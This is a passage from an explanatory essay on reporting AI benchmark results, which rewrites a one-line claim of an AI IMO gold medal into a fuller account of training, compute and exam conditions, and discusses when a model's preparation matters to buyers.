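Equal training is mainly a way to compare models with each other. Zhang notes that it shows which model adapts best to new training data, while ordinary testing shows which model works best immediately.

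### Rewriting a gold-medal announcement

News reports and companies tend to reduce all of this to one number. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it highlighted the 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, while ARC Prize recorded both that score and the 62.7%, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%...* (2026). An IMO medal hides even more. NVIDIA disclosed enough about its 2026 entry for us to replace "AI wins gold at the IMO" with something much more informative:

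NVIDIA's system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, one point above the gold cut-off of 29, which 55 of 666 students reached. It solved problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 and got one point on each of the others. Official IMO graders marked its proofs. Before the contest, the developers fine-tuned one version of the model on 414,890 examples from 15,818 problems and trained another on 9,597 problems with reinforcement learning. During the exam, the system had the students' time limit and no tools or internet access. It began with 384 attempts at each problem, chose its own submissions and used about 4,800 GPU-hours. The students worked alone, after years of training that nobody has measured. The result shows that a system with this preparation and computing power can solve most of a new olympiad paper in the time allowed. It does not show that the system is as able as a student who scored 30, or how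 well it would do at research.

This version is about thirty times as long as the headline but would still fit on half a page. Its training figures leave out any olympiad material in the pretraining text, and a single run can't show how often the system would reach gold. A price in dollars would also mean more to most readers than GPU-hours. If a company doesn't know or won't disclose one of these facts, it should say so, since readers may otherwise assume the missing detail doesn't matter.

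### When preparation doesn't matter

Many people who use AI have no reason to adjust for preparation. If a model gives a mathematician a correct proof, the proof is valid whether the model had practised on ten similar problems or ten million. A company that wants to automate a task can test models on that task and choose the best one. Hong tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and all of them fell short of Epoch's standard for employees. Knowing how the models were trained would not have changed that result.

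In these cases, thorough preparation is an advantage. It becomes a concern again when the work changes. A model that has practised on one company's invoices may handle them perfectly but fail when a new supplier uses a different format. A buyer who expects such changes should also test the model on unfamiliar invoices.
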